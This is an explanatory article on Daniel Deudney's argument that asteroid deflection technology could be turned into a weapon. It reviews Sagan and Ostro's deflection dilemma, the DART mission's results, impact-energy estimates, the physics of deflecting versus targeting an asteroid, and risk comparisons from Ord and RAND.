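# Daniel Deudney on asteroid deflection as a weapon and a catastrophic risk

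## The asteroid hazard and the warning Deudney inherited

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the technology that could save the Earth from an asteroid could also send one into it, with more destructive energy than all nuclear weapons. He would let only a consortium of leading states develop the technology, but he does not want humanity to abandon it, because a large natural impact will come eventually. He writes about asteroid redirection, which means deliberately changing an asteroid's orbit for any purpose. Deflection is redirection that makes an asteroid miss the Earth, and targeting is redirection that makes one hit a chosen body or place.

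Deudney studies nuclear weapons, outer space, energy, the environment and the theory of international relations. According to *Daniel Deudney*, a short biography from the Global Governance Forum, he has degrees from Yale, George Washington University and Princeton, worked as a Senate aide on energy and the environment in the late 1970s, and held a research post at the Worldwatch Institute in Washington in the early 1980s. His best-known earlier book, *Bounding Power* (2007), examines how states can escape anarchy without falling into despotism, a concern that recurs in his writing on space.

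Deudney (2020) makes the case at book length in *Dark Skies*, and two short essays followed. *Planet wars* (2022), which Open Forum republished, came out shortly before NASA's DART mission struck an asteroid to change its orbit. *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (2023), written for The Space Review, came out after the mission had succeeded. The asteroid argument is one of several in *Dark Skies*. The tenth chapter lists six existential threats that Deudney thinks expansion into space makes more likely, and he puts asteroid weapons under the one he calls "natural threat amplification". *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, describes this as an increased possibility, "even if still slight".

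In *Dark Skies*, Deudney criticizes what he calls space expansionism, the belief that a growing human presence in space is desirable and inevitable. He divides it into three kinds. Advocates of military space expansionism, whom he associates with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, seek armed advantage in space. Advocates of habitat space expansionism, whom he associates with the Russian pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, want colonies on Mars and the asteroids, mining, and large structures in orbit. Advocates of planetary security space expansionism, among whom he names the writer Arthur C. Clarke and the astronomer Carl Sagan, want to use space for the Earth's benefit, with satellites that check compliance with arms control and environmental agreements. Perkovich (2022), reviewing the book, describes "Earth improvers" who want to watch the globe from space for such threats.

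Deudney supports planetary security, in which he includes planetary defence, the work of finding asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth and preventing the impact. He wants military expansion into space curbed and human settlement there given up for at least the next several centuries, though he grants that in the very long term humanity must leave the Earth to survive. Asteroid redirection is a difficulty for his position because planetary defence requires it, but so do the plans of the colonists and miners he hopes to restrain.

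### What an impact does

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to the Earth's orbit. When one hits, it releases its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. (Deudney, in the 2023 essay, leaves out the half.) Mass grows with volume, and volume with the cube of the diameter. For a sphere of diameter d, density ρ and speed v, this gives

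E = (π/12) ρ d³ v²

Doubling an asteroid's speed quadruples its kinetic energy, and doubling its diameter multiplies that energy by eight. A stony asteroid one kilometre across, with a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a speed of 20 kilometres per second, carries about 75,000 megatons. One megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, roughly 4.2 × 10^15 joules.

The largest impact of modern times occurred over the Tunguska region of Siberia in June 1908, which Deudney's 2023 essay misdates to 1907. According to Scientific American's *Asteroid Tugboat* (2003), a rocky asteroid about 60 metres wide exploded some six kilometres up with a force of about 10 megatons and flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Deudney gives 15 to 30 megatons. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a 60-metre stony body carries about 9 megatons of energy at 15 kilometres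 per second and about 16 at 20. Much smaller objects can also hurt people. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, note that the shockwave from a 19-metre asteroid sent over a thousand people to hospital around Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

The Chicxulub impact, which struck near today's Yucatan Peninsula about 66 million years ago, is at the other end of the scale. The object was 10 to 15 kilometres across, and Deudney puts its energy at some 100 million megatons, which agrees well with the formula. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, describes a series of disasters, each killing organisms that the previous one had weakened. Fire burned vegetation across the planet, dust darkened the sky until plants could barely photosynthesise, temperatures fell below freezing, acid rain followed, the ozone layer thinned, and a long period of greenhouse warming came last. The dinosaurs and about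 three quarters of all other species died out.

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis from the charity Founders Pledge ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body), reproduces figures from *Dark Skies* in a table that puts all nuclear weapons since 1945 at 13,000 megatons. A stony asteroid travelling at 20 kilometres per second needs a diameter of roughly 560 metres to match that. The table also lists 4 million megatons for asteroids of 100 to 300 metres, which must be the total for the whole size class, since one 300-metre asteroid carries about 2,000. The publisher's summary of *Dark Skies* describes destructive potential "millions of times" that of all nuclear weapons. That can be true only of a very large number of objects taken together, since even the Chicxulub impact released less than eight thousand times the energy of the 13,000 megatons.

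### The planetoid bomb

The idea of using asteroids as weapons predates any serious programme to defend against them. In January 1962 Dandridge Cole, an American aerospace thinker, warned the American Astronautical Society that the Soviet Union might be able to divert a near-Earth asteroid onto a target by 1970. Two years later, in *Islands in Space*, Cole and Donald Cox proposed that such a weapon, which they called the planetoid bomb, might serve as the ultimate deterrent.

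Cole and Cox's design, as Deudney retells it in *Planet wars*, was a "captured planetoid" between two and eight kilometres across, held in orbit until someone chose to bring it down. It would strike with several million megatons, dig a crater 30 to 80 kilometres wide and destroy whole countries through ground shock. Cole and Cox gave several reasons for thinking this an ideal deterrent. Bringing the planetoid down would take at least several hours, so an enemy would not fear a surprise attack. Nobody could intercept or deflect it, even with several days' notice. It would produce no fallout, so they thought it would do far less harm than a general nuclear war. And an attacker would risk little retaliation, because the victim would struggle to tell the strike from a natural catastrophe.

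These reasons conflict. A deterrent works by convincing an enemy that a known party will answer an attack, whereas a strike that passes for a natural accident is useful mainly to someone who wants to attack first and escape blame. The comparison with nuclear war is even weaker in hindsight. Cole and Cox wrote before research in the early 1980s tied the death of the dinosaurs to an impact, and before scientists had worked out how dust from a large impact affects the climate. Sagan later estimated that the impact of an object a little over two kilometres across, with an energy of nearly a million megatons, would cause a global catastrophe and kill a significant fraction of humanity. The planetoid bomb would have been several times more energetic, and whoever dropped it would also have suffered the effects.

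The idea survived anyway. Sagan reports that in the early 1980s some people in the American weapons establishment argued that the Soviets might use near-Earth asteroids in a first strike, an alleged plan called "Ivan's Hammer", and that some suggested the United States should learn to do the same.

### Sagan and Ostro's case for waiting

Cole and Cox had set out to design a weapon, whereas Sagan started with the problem of protecting Earth from asteroids. By the early 1990s, scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories, short of missions after the Cold War, had taken up asteroid defence, and the physicist Edward Teller was publicly urging tests that included nuclear explosives. Sagan raised the danger of misuse in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1992. In 1994 he and Steven Ostro of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory discussed it again in a short piece for Nature, *Dangers of asteroid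 deflection*, and in a longer policy magazine article, *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*. The longer article appeared that summer, shortly before fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter.

When Sagan and Ostro wrote, astronomers knew of some 200 asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, out of an estimated 2,000 at least a kilometre wide and 320,000 at least 100 metres wide. Sagan and Ostro set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a diameter of about 1.5 kilometres. An impact of that size would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. It happens once every few hundred thousand years, so the chance in any one century is one in a few thousand. Sagan was not consistent about this figure, and at one point in *Pale Blue Dot* he puts it at almost one in a thousand. Surveys since then have found most of the dangerous asteroids.

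To compare the hazard with others, they average the deaths over the years between impacts. An event that kills 1.5 billion people every 500,000 years averages 3,000 deaths a year, while tobacco was killing about 3 million. They accept the objection that the end of civilisation is a different kind of disaster from a large number of separate deaths, but answer that asteroids must then be compared with other threats of that kind, such as new pandemics or runaway global warming, and nobody had shown that asteroids ranked first.

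A survey would probably identify a threatening asteroid many decades or even centuries before it struck. If so, humanity loses almost nothing by waiting to build a deflection system until such an asteroid is found, and the technology should be cheaper and safer by then. The case for waiting depends heavily on this long warning, because delay would be risky if the warning were short.

Developing deflection early, on the other hand, would create a new danger. Sagan and Ostro hold that whoever can make an asteroid miss the Earth can make another one hit it. They concede that hitting is harder, though not by orders of magnitude. Their example is the asteroid 1991 OA, about a kilometre wide, which in 2070 will come within 4.5 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit. With Alan Harris of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Greg Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory, they calculated that nuclear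 explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make it hit the Earth. That is little more than the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, but the impact would release more than a thousand times as much energy, nearly all of it from the asteroid's own motion. By their own threshold, however, 1991 OA is too small to cause a global catastrophe, since it has less than a third of the volume of a 1.5-kilometre body.

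The hundred or so large asteroids then catalogued could offer only one such opportunity a century. A full inventory of 2,000 would offer twenty times as many, or one every five years. Sagan and Ostro therefore write that an attacker with a full catalogue might need no more than a few years to choose an asteroid, move it and bring it down. In *Pale Blue Dot* Sagan shortens this to a year.

Sagan and Ostro respond to the assurance that only a madman would steer an asteroid toward the Earth by noting that madmen exist and sometimes govern modern industrial states. They cite Hitler and Stalin. In early 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany, including what its people needed for bare survival, and Sagan and Ostro doubt that the threat of nuclear retaliation would have stopped him if he had had nuclear weapons. In *Pale Blue Dot* Sagan considers the good objection that Hitler's subordinates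 did not carry out the order, and that surely one of the many people needed to move an asteroid would also refuse. He answers that a secretive and self-confident totalitarian state could tell its technicians that the asteroid was already heading for the Earth and that their job was to turn it away.

Sagan and Ostro therefore conclude that deflection should wait until someone finds a threatening object. They argue that anyone who takes precautions against a natural risk of one in a few thousand per century should also take precautions against misuse, which has "unknown but probably much higher annual probabilities". Their conclusion depends on this comparison, but they calculate only the natural risk and guess at the risk of misuse.

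Sagan named the problem the deflection dilemma in *Pale Blue Dot*. "If we develop and deploy this technology, it may do us in", he writes, but without it some asteroid or comet may do the same. He thought the dilemma could be solved because the human danger is near while the natural one is remote, which leaves decades and probably centuries to build better political institutions first. He did not want to wait for ever, and imagined people learning cautiously to move asteroids under 100 metres and doing it routinely by perhaps the twenty-second century.

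Sagan and Ostro acknowledge two reasons to be less alarmed. Many nations would presumably be watching an asteroid as easy to move as 1991 OA when it came near. Moving one would also take a series of explosions, because a single push of more than about one metre per second would break it apart, and this would give others a chance to notice before the asteroid was on course. Neither reason reassures them much. They ask whether anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, and whether an attacker might hide the flashes behind the asteroid itself. They also call it "wildly unrealistic" to hope that the technology could be spread among many nations to balance one another, or confined to the United Nations.

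Long-period comets are the exception to the argument from time. They fall in from far beyond the outermost planet and give a few months' warning at most, so waiting does leave the Earth exposed to them. Sagan and Ostro estimate that comets of all kinds, though rare, may make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard because they are fast. Sagan and Ostro accept the exposure to long-period comets because they judged that a defence was probably more than the world could afford and would bring risks that seemed to them even more unacceptable.

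### Whether they opposed the search itself

Deudney writes in the 2023 essay that Sagan and Ostro (whom he calls Sagan's student, though Ostro was by then a senior research scientist) urged delay in testing and deploying the technology "and even surveying". This misreads their 1994 article, which describes Spaceguard, a proposed survey with six telescopes around the world that would find more than 95 per cent of the large asteroids within 30 years for $300 million. They say the survey is arguably "a reasonable and cost-effective precaution", but that building the means of deflection in advance is "quite another matter". Their case for waiting depends on a survey, which would provide decades of warning.

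In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan also supports tracking asteroids and comets. He writes that it "is prudent, it's good science", and that it is cheap. David Morrison, the NASA astronomer who led the Spaceguard study, knew both Sagan and Teller. In *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth*, he recalls that around the time of a 1993 conference on the hazard, the two were bitter opponents on nuclear weapons, but both wanted action on asteroids and comets that began with a survey.

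The misreading could arise from a passage one page after Sagan praises surveillance, where he warns that it may be "a kind of booby trap". Maps showing 30,000 asteroids around the Earth might frighten the public into demanding defences against threats that do not exist, and those defences could be misused. He and Ostro give the same warning in their article. They recommend determining orbits more accurately, assessing the threat honestly and educating the public, and Sagan adds that the survey's results should "of course" be public.

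Deudney's main disagreement with Sagan and Ostro is about who would attack. He thinks an asteroid attack by one group on Earth against another has little military appeal because, as with large-scale nuclear war, the resulting climate collapse would harm the attacker too. He thinks an attack becomes plausible once people have settled Mars and the asteroids and begun to quarrel with Earth or one another. Sagan believed the asteroid hazard would oblige humanity to establish "a formidable human presence throughout the inner Solar System", provided that politics on Earth matured first. Deudney thinks that presence would create the conditions under which someone might want to use an asteroid as a weapon.

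## Whether the power to deflect is the power to aim

Deudney's argument depends on an engineering claim that he has made in a stronger and a weaker form. In his 2022 essay for Open Forum, he calls the technologies for diverting an asteroid away from the Earth "essentially identical" to those for directing one towards it. In the 2023 essay, he writes that "to a first approximation" the main difference is what the technology's users intend. The later wording allows for some technical difference between deflection and targeting, but he does not say how large it is.

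Deudney's 2023 essay divides the uses of what he calls Asteroid Redirection Technology into three. Protective redirection (PART) keeps asteroids from hitting the Earth. Constructive redirection (CART) brings them to miners and builders, who would first want their metals and later their raw material for space infrastructure and large habitats. Destructive redirection (DART, a name borrowed from NASA's mission) uses them as weapons.

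Deudney expects mining and building in space to develop the accuracy that a weapon would need. Planetary defence would give engineers little practice because it would rarely have to move anything. Mining and building, he argues, will be viable only if "extremely precise" redirection becomes routine and happens on a massive scale. He compares redirection's role in a space economy to that of the railway and the steamship in the Industrial Revolution.

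### What the DART mission demonstrated

On 26 September 2022 a 580-kilogram spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide, at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, so telescopes on Earth could measure the effect by timing its orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA aimed to shorten the orbit by at least 73 seconds, according to the Space.com article *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard*. The impact shortened it by about 33 minutes, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026).

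The push changed Dimorphos's speed along its orbit by a tiny amount, first estimated at 2.7 millimetres per second. That estimate may be slightly high, because *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) attributes up to 4 of the 33 minutes cut from the orbital period to the asteroid's change of shape. The two asteroids also slowed together in their orbit around the Sun, by 11.7 micrometres per second with an uncertainty of 1.3, according to Makadia and colleagues (2026) in *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*. This is the first measurement of a human-caused change in a celestial body's path around the Sun. Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid’s orbital path around the sun* converts it to about 370 metres per year.

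Roughly half of the push came from debris, which flew backwards out of the crater and drove the asteroid forwards, as exhaust drives a rocket. Makadia and colleagues estimate that the asteroid gained 2.0 times the momentum the spacecraft brought. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reconstructed the debris cloud from images and got a ratio of 2.13 ± 0.19. In their representative model, debris faster than one metre per second made up 4 per cent of the ejected mass but supplied 71 per cent of the extra push.

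The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached Didymos and Dimorphos in late 2026. Its first results, released on 25 November, show a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. One side of the asteroid looks flattened, it now tumbles as it orbits, and hundreds of boulders move around the two bodies. Researchers need Dimorphos's mass to calculate how much momentum the DART impact delivered, and they cannot get it from Hera's pictures alone. Kurosawa and Takada (2026), in *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact*, suspect that existing estimates of that momentum are too low. GeekRadar's *Hera finds a crater as wide as one face of Dimorphos* (2026) reports that the agency planned to bring Hera within about 13 kilometres in December.

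Deudney wrote before the impact that success would demonstrate "a destructive capability vastly exceeding that of nuclear weapons". The impact demonstrated no such capability. The spacecraft struck with the energy of about 2.6 tons of TNT, and Dimorphos could not have broken away towards the Earth because Didymos's gravity holds it. An asteroid of the same size and density hitting the Earth at 20 kilometres per second would release about 130 megatons, which is more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded but only one per cent of Deudney's figure of 13,000 megatons for all nuclear weapons.

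His comparison in the 2023 essay is fairer. He calls the mission a very small proof of concept and likens it to Enrico Fermi's first controlled fission experiment in 1942, which led to a bomb within three years. He also notes that the Manhattan Project had vast resources and a wartime rival to fear, whereas planetary defence is short of money and moves slowly. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February, more than three years after the impact, that space officials acknowledged humanity still had no way to deflect the tens of thousands of city-destroying asteroids that nobody had yet tracked.

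### How much energy the asteroids hold

Deudney also estimates that near-Earth objects together hold "some seven or eight orders of magnitude" more destructive energy than all nuclear weapons, or ten million to a hundred million times as much. He presents this as a rough figure, but counts of these asteroids are now good enough to check it.

A one-kilometre asteroid moving at 20 kilometres per second carries about 65,000 megatons of kinetic energy if its density is 2,600 kilograms per cubic metre, as Makadia and colleagues found for Didymos. The denser stone assumed earlier gives 75,000. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) estimate in *NEOMOD 3* that 830 near-Earth objects, give or take 60, are wider than a kilometre and about 20,000 are wider than 140 metres. Since energy grows with the cube of the diameter, the few largest bodies account for most of the total. The table below uses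 the Didymos density and the same speed throughout.

| Near-Earth objects | Approximate energy in megatons |
|---|---|
| All those under 1 km | 60 million |
| All those over 1 km, without the two below | 500 million to 1 billion |
| Eros, about 17 km wide | 300 million |
| Ganymed, about 38 km wide | 3.5 billion |
| Total | 4.4 to 4.9 billion |

The second row is the least certain because it depends on how quickly the number of asteroids falls as size increases. It assumes that, up to ten kilometres, the number is inversely proportional to the diameter raised to a power between 2 and 2.5.

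The total is about 350,000 times the 13,000 megatons, or five and a half orders of magnitude greater, so Deudney's figure is roughly 30 to 300 times too high. Most of the total comes from a single body, Ganymed, which counts as a near-Earth object by definition, although its orbit stays some 50 million kilometres from the Earth's. Without Ganymed, the ratio falls below 100,000. Even if the nuclear arsenal were a tenth as large, the ratio with Ganymed included would be about 3.5 million, still below Deudney's figure.

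The energy tables in *Dark Skies* (7.4.A and 7.4.B) are more accurate. The shortened version by Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge analysis, lists 4 million megatons for asteroids of 100 to 300 metres and 8 million for those of 300 to 500 metres. Both figures are reasonable as totals for whole size classes. Interpolating between the counts of Nesvorný and colleagues gives about 9 million megatons for the smaller class and 12 million for the larger, so Deudney's figures are, if anything, low. The next row in Ruhl's version, 100 million megatons for the Chicxulub impact, is for a single object, and a reader could easily assume the other rows are too.

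Deudney compares the jump in energy from nuclear weapons to asteroids with the earlier jump from chemical explosives to thermonuclear weapons. But the earlier jump compares single bombs, while his asteroid figure is the total energy of thousands of objects that nobody could use together. One kilometre-wide asteroid has about 1,300 times the energy of the largest bomb. That is still alarming, since it is five times the energy of all the nuclear weapons in his table combined.

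### Why missing is easier than hitting

In *Dark Skies*, Deudney attributes the main objection to his premise to James Oberg, an advocate of planetary defence. Oberg answered Sagan that changing an orbit to strike a chosen target is harder than changing it to avoid one. Al Globus, who favours space settlement, makes the same point in *Not so dark skies*, his review of the book for The Space Review. Ruhl explains that a defender can send the asteroid anywhere except the Earth, while an attacker has to make it hit the Earth.

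A simple formula shows how large the difference can be. A push along an asteroid's direction of motion changes the size of its orbit and so the time it takes to go round. For a nearly circular orbit, a one per cent change in speed changes the orbital period by about three per cent. The asteroid then runs further ahead or behind on every lap, and its displacement after a time t is about

shift ≈ 3 × velocity change × t

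If an asteroid is on course to hit the centre of the Earth in ten years, a defender must move it by at least one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres, which takes a velocity change of about 0.7 centimetres per second. If an asteroid will instead miss the Earth by 0.05 astronomical units (7.5 million kilometres), an attacker who wants it to hit in ten years must change its velocity by about 8 metres per second, more than a thousand times as much. The second figure is for a case that favours the attacker, because the formula covers only an asteroid that crosses the Earth's orbit too early or too late. If the two orbits do not meet, the attacker must also change the shape or tilt of the asteroid's orbit, which can take a far larger push.

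By the same formula, the DART mission will have shifted Didymos by about 11 kilometres after ten years. If Dimorphos had been travelling alone, the 2.7 millimetres per second change in its velocity would have moved it about 2,600 kilometres in that time. So a similar spacecraft could deflect a similar asteroid given about 25 years, but closing the gap in the example would take nearly 3,000 such impacts.

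Sagan and Ostro accepted that steering an asteroid into the Earth was harder than steering one away, but replied that a fuller catalogue would contain asteroids that needed less of a push. A fuller catalogue does help, because if close passes are scattered evenly around the Earth, the number within a given distance grows with the square of that distance. The closest pass in a catalogue four times as long should therefore be about half as far away, so the asteroid would need about half the push.

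For the largest asteroids, most of that effect has already happened. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known objects wider than a kilometre and estimates that 50 remain to be found. Sagan and Ostro assumed there were 2,000. At the rate they used, 874 would offer one opportunity about every eleven years, rather than every five. The closest pass among the 874 should be about a third as far away as the closest among the hundred or so large asteroids they knew of, and finding the last 50 will hardly change that.

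Their reply will become stronger for smaller asteroids as more of them are found. NASA lists 11,373 known objects wider than 140 metres and estimates that 14,000 are still missing. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) puts the catalogue of all sizes at 40,792 asteroids, and according to GPS Daily's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered!*, the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should add tens of thousands. But a 140-metre asteroid has an impact energy of only about 180 megatons, so many of the additional candidates would threaten a region but could not cause the global catastrophe that concerned Sagan and Ostro.

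### Steering, watching and pushing back

An attacker would also need to know exactly what a push would do. Globus notes that the result depends on what the asteroid is made of, and that small forces such as the pressure of sunlight keep acting on it until impact. In the example above, an attacker has to move the asteroid 7.5 million kilometres to within one Earth radius, so the velocity change must be accurate to better than one part in a thousand. The Earth's gravity loosens this requirement somewhat by pulling in near misses.

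The DART mission came nowhere near such accuracy, and did not need to. It changed Dimorphos's orbital period by 27 times the required minimum, which was considered a major success. Even after four years of study, Song and colleagues' estimate of the momentum factor is uncertain by about 9 per cent. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) estimates that the push was crooked enough to tilt Dimorphos's orbit by nearly a degree. Observers also found that the orbital period dropped by about another 30 seconds in the weeks after the impact, and *Gravitational scattering of ejecta in the Didymos system* (2025) rules out one proposed explanation. Someone deflecting an asteroid can allow for such surprises by pushing harder than necessary, but an attacker cannot.

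This would be a nearly complete answer to Deudney if all deflection worked by collision. However, some planetary defenders want precise control over an asteroid's path, which is much of what targeting requires. In *Threat Mitigation*, the former astronaut Russell Schweickart and three co-authors propose a spacecraft that would dock with an asteroid and push it gently for months while a radio transponder reported its position. They warn that an uncontrolled push might only postpone an impact by a few years, so any serious method must be able to steer the asteroid to "a specific end state". Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, go further and consider moving asteroids that pose no immediate danger into safer orbits.

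Such a spacecraft lacks force. Schweickart and colleagues calculate that theirs would need about four months to change the speed of a 200-metre asteroid by 0.2 centimetres per second, which they regard as typical for a deflection 10 to 20 years before an impact. At that rate, a change of 8 metres per second would take about 1,300 years. Boley and Byers describe a different danger, that a spacecraft visiting an asteroid could accidentally collide with it and put it on a path that later leads to the Earth.

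Critics also expect others to notice an attack and undo it. Globus argues that any reasonable defence programme would track all the large asteroids near the Earth's orbit and detect tampering long before an impact. He concedes that a spy inside the tracking organisation might hide the new path, so he suggests having several independent tracking operations. Ruhl adds that the defender could deflect the asteroid again. With ten years left before impact, that takes the same velocity change as any other deflection, 0.7 centimetres per second, and with one year left it takes about ten times as much.

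The re-deflection argument is strong in principle, but it assumes a deflection system that does not yet exist. It also complicates Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait and Deudney's wish to restrict the technology, because the best protection against a misdirected asteroid is the ability to redirect it.

### Whether mining would close the gap

Globus partly accepts Deudney's argument about mining. If a vigorous industry routinely moved asteroids, he writes, targeting would someday become practical. But he thinks miners would more likely send a factory to the asteroid and ship home only the refined products, in which case mining would do little to make targeting practical.

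The quantities involved favour Globus, at least at first. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, models a pilot plant for a settlement with an output of 100 tonnes a year. Dimorphos, a small asteroid, has a mass of nearly 3 million tonnes, so early operators would have no reason to move anything near that size. Turyshev thinks resource pilots are credible within 10 to 20 years with sustained investment, but expects a broad space industry to take decades longer. A mature industry that built large habitats might well want whole asteroids delivered, as Deudney supposes. It would then need large pushes under continuous control, a combination that neither the DART mission nor Schweickart's spacecraft offers.

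Deudney's stronger claim is therefore wrong about present technology. Pushing an asteroid by less than a centimetre per second so that it misses the Earth is much easier than pushing one by several metres per second, accurate to a tenth of a per cent, so that it hits. The difference is smaller for Sagan and Ostro's closer candidates, but it remains. His weaker claim could become true in a solar system where companies routinely haul large asteroids around, because a delivery and an attack would then differ mainly in intent. That is also roughly the world in which he expects an attack. Whether it arrives depends on whether it will be cheaper to move the asteroid or the factory, which nobody can yet tell.

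## Natural impacts compared with deliberate misuse

Sagan and Ostro opposed building a deflection system in advance because they thought people were more likely to misuse it than to need it. An inequality makes the comparison exact. Having the means of deflection ready before anyone finds a threatening asteroid raises the total risk if

m > N × s × e

N is the chance per century of a natural impact that causes a global catastrophe. s is the share of those impacts that would come too soon for a defence begun only after discovery, and e is the chance that a ready-made defence would stop one. On the other side of the inequality, m is the extra chance per century of a catastrophe that people cause, on purpose or by accident, because the capability exists. The inequality treats natural and human-caused catastrophes as equally bad.

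### How the odds have changed

Sagan and Ostro put the odds against finding an asteroid on course for a catastrophic impact in the twenty-first century at 5,000 to 1. The case for early development is strongest if every such asteroid would arrive too soon for a defence to be developed after its discovery, and if a defence developed in advance would always work. On those assumptions, the break-even chance of misuse is 1 in 5,000 per century, or 1 in 500,000 per year. But Sagan and Ostro expected decades of warning. If only one impact in ten came too soon, the break-even chance would be 1 in 50,000 per century. They compared misuse with the whole natural risk, which is a harder test than their argument had to pass.

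Astronomers have since found almost all the large asteroids, and Stevenson notes in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence* that none of the known ones poses a real risk of collision in the next century or so. The remaining risk comes from undiscovered asteroids and from comets. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) takes estimates of this risk from *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hits the Earth is about 1 in 5,000 in an average century, but Ord puts it at 1 in 120,000 for the next century, given what astronomers have found. Comets, which are much harder to track, plausibly add about the same amount of risk.

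NASA's count from August 2025 gives a similar estimate. About 5 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre are still undiscovered, so about 5 per cent of the original risk should remain, or roughly 1 in 90,000 per century. Newberry points out that if the best population models are right, astronomers have already found all of these asteroids, and the remaining risk reflects uncertainty about the models.

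The table shows the break-even chance of misuse if a ready-made defence would prevent one impact in ten that a late start would not. The one-in-ten figure is an illustration, since nobody has estimated the real one.

| Hazard | Natural chance per century | Break-even chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids of 1–10 km, before the surveys | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Asteroids of 1–10 km, now | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
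| Asteroids of 1–10 km and comets, now | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| Asteroids over 10 km, now | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 1.5 billion |

When the natural risk is lower, a smaller chance of misuse is therefore enough for the capability to do net harm. A 1 in 50,000 chance of misuse per century would have been small compared with the natural risk as people understood it in 1994, but it is more than twice the asteroid risk that remains. The survey that Sagan and Ostro supported has strengthened their case for waiting. If astronomers did find a large asteroid on course for the Earth, N would jump to nearly 1 and the argument would favor developing the capability, as Sagan and Ostro intended.

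The odds are very different for smaller asteroids, which would devastate a region rather than the world. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, a 2025 paper in The Planetary Science Journal, finds that an impact by an asteroid wider than 140 metres is more likely than any given person being struck by lightning. If small asteroids are each as likely to hit as large ones, the 14,000 of this size that NASA thinks it has yet to find carry a combined chance of about 1 in 330 per century. A ready-made defence would be far more useful against these asteroids, and misuse would have to be far more likely to outweigh that benefit. Comparing the two risks by probability alone is slightly misleading, because most natural impacts would fall on sea or empty land, while an attacker would aim for a city.

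No one has ever tried to steer an asteroid into the Earth, so there is no record from which to measure the probability of misuse, and every value of m is a guess. In *The Precipice*, Ord judges that a self-inflicted impact is "extremely unlikely, yet may still be the bigger risk". Both can be true, because even a chance of 1 in 500,000 per century would exceed the table's break-even for asteroids and comets together.

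Ord also suggests that nuclear explosions might be the best method to develop, since they are powerful enough to knock an asteroid off course but too crude to aim it at a particular country. Their imprecision would not stop an attacker who was content to hit the Earth anywhere. Sagan and Ostro also expected engineers to use the explosions more precisely than Ord assumes. They thought one big blast unwise, because nobody can know its exact yield or how firmly the asteroid holds together, and preferred to "herd" the asteroid with smaller blasts while tracking its path after each one. This would provide much of the control that Ord hopes nuclear explosions lack.

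### Attacks between states on Earth

Deudney gives no probabilities. In his essay for Open Forum, he defends keeping the technology by arguing that an impact is inevitable. But an impact that is nearly certain over several million years is still very unlikely in any one century, and Sagan and Ostro took the long interval between impacts as a reason to wait.

Deudney thinks states on Earth are unlikely to attack each other with asteroids because the climate damage would make such an attack "an indirect form of suicide", as he puts it in the 2023 essay. This is a good argument about governments that want to survive, but it does not answer Sagan and Ostro, who worried about rulers like Hitler in 1945 and about a religious fanatic trying to hasten the Day of Judgment. Deudney mentions their deranged dictators and terrorists but does not explain why the prospect of suicide would deter them.

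The argument also works only for large asteroids. RAND, an American research institute, examined asteroids as weapons in an appendix to *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* (2002), and agreed that those wider than a kilometre are useless for deterrence because nobody would believe a threat of mass extinction. The useful ones are between a few tens and a few hundred metres wide, with effects like those of nuclear weapons. Most asteroids of that size would not affect the attacker's own climate, so RAND had to give other reasons for doubting that anyone would use them.

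One reason is that, even with the best preparation, RAND estimated that an asteroid would take months to arrive after the decision to use it. An opponent could use those months to force the attacker to give up, and the attacker's own government might change its mind or fall. An asteroid already on its way looks hard to stop, which makes the threat slightly more credible, but the owner would still have to convince everyone beforehand that it would go through with a devastating attack despite having months to reconsider.

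RAND also thought the weapon would be far too expensive. Moving even a small iron asteroid on a month's notice would mean throwing several tens of tons of its material into space, in tens of thousands of shots, from a machine already delivered to the asteroid. The Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, and RAND expected the infrastructure for asteroid weapons to cost at least ten times as much. Chemical and biological weapons cost even less than nuclear ones. RAND concluded that asteroid weapons were "likely to remain safely in the realm of science fiction".

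Globus adds that nuclear weapons are easier to hide and aim than asteroids, and that someone who wanted to wreck the whole planet could use enough of them to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan and Ostro had already addressed part of this argument, writing that they knew of no way other than deflecting an asteroid for a *small* number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation. An asteroid might therefore appeal to a state whose arsenal was too small to cause a nuclear winter.

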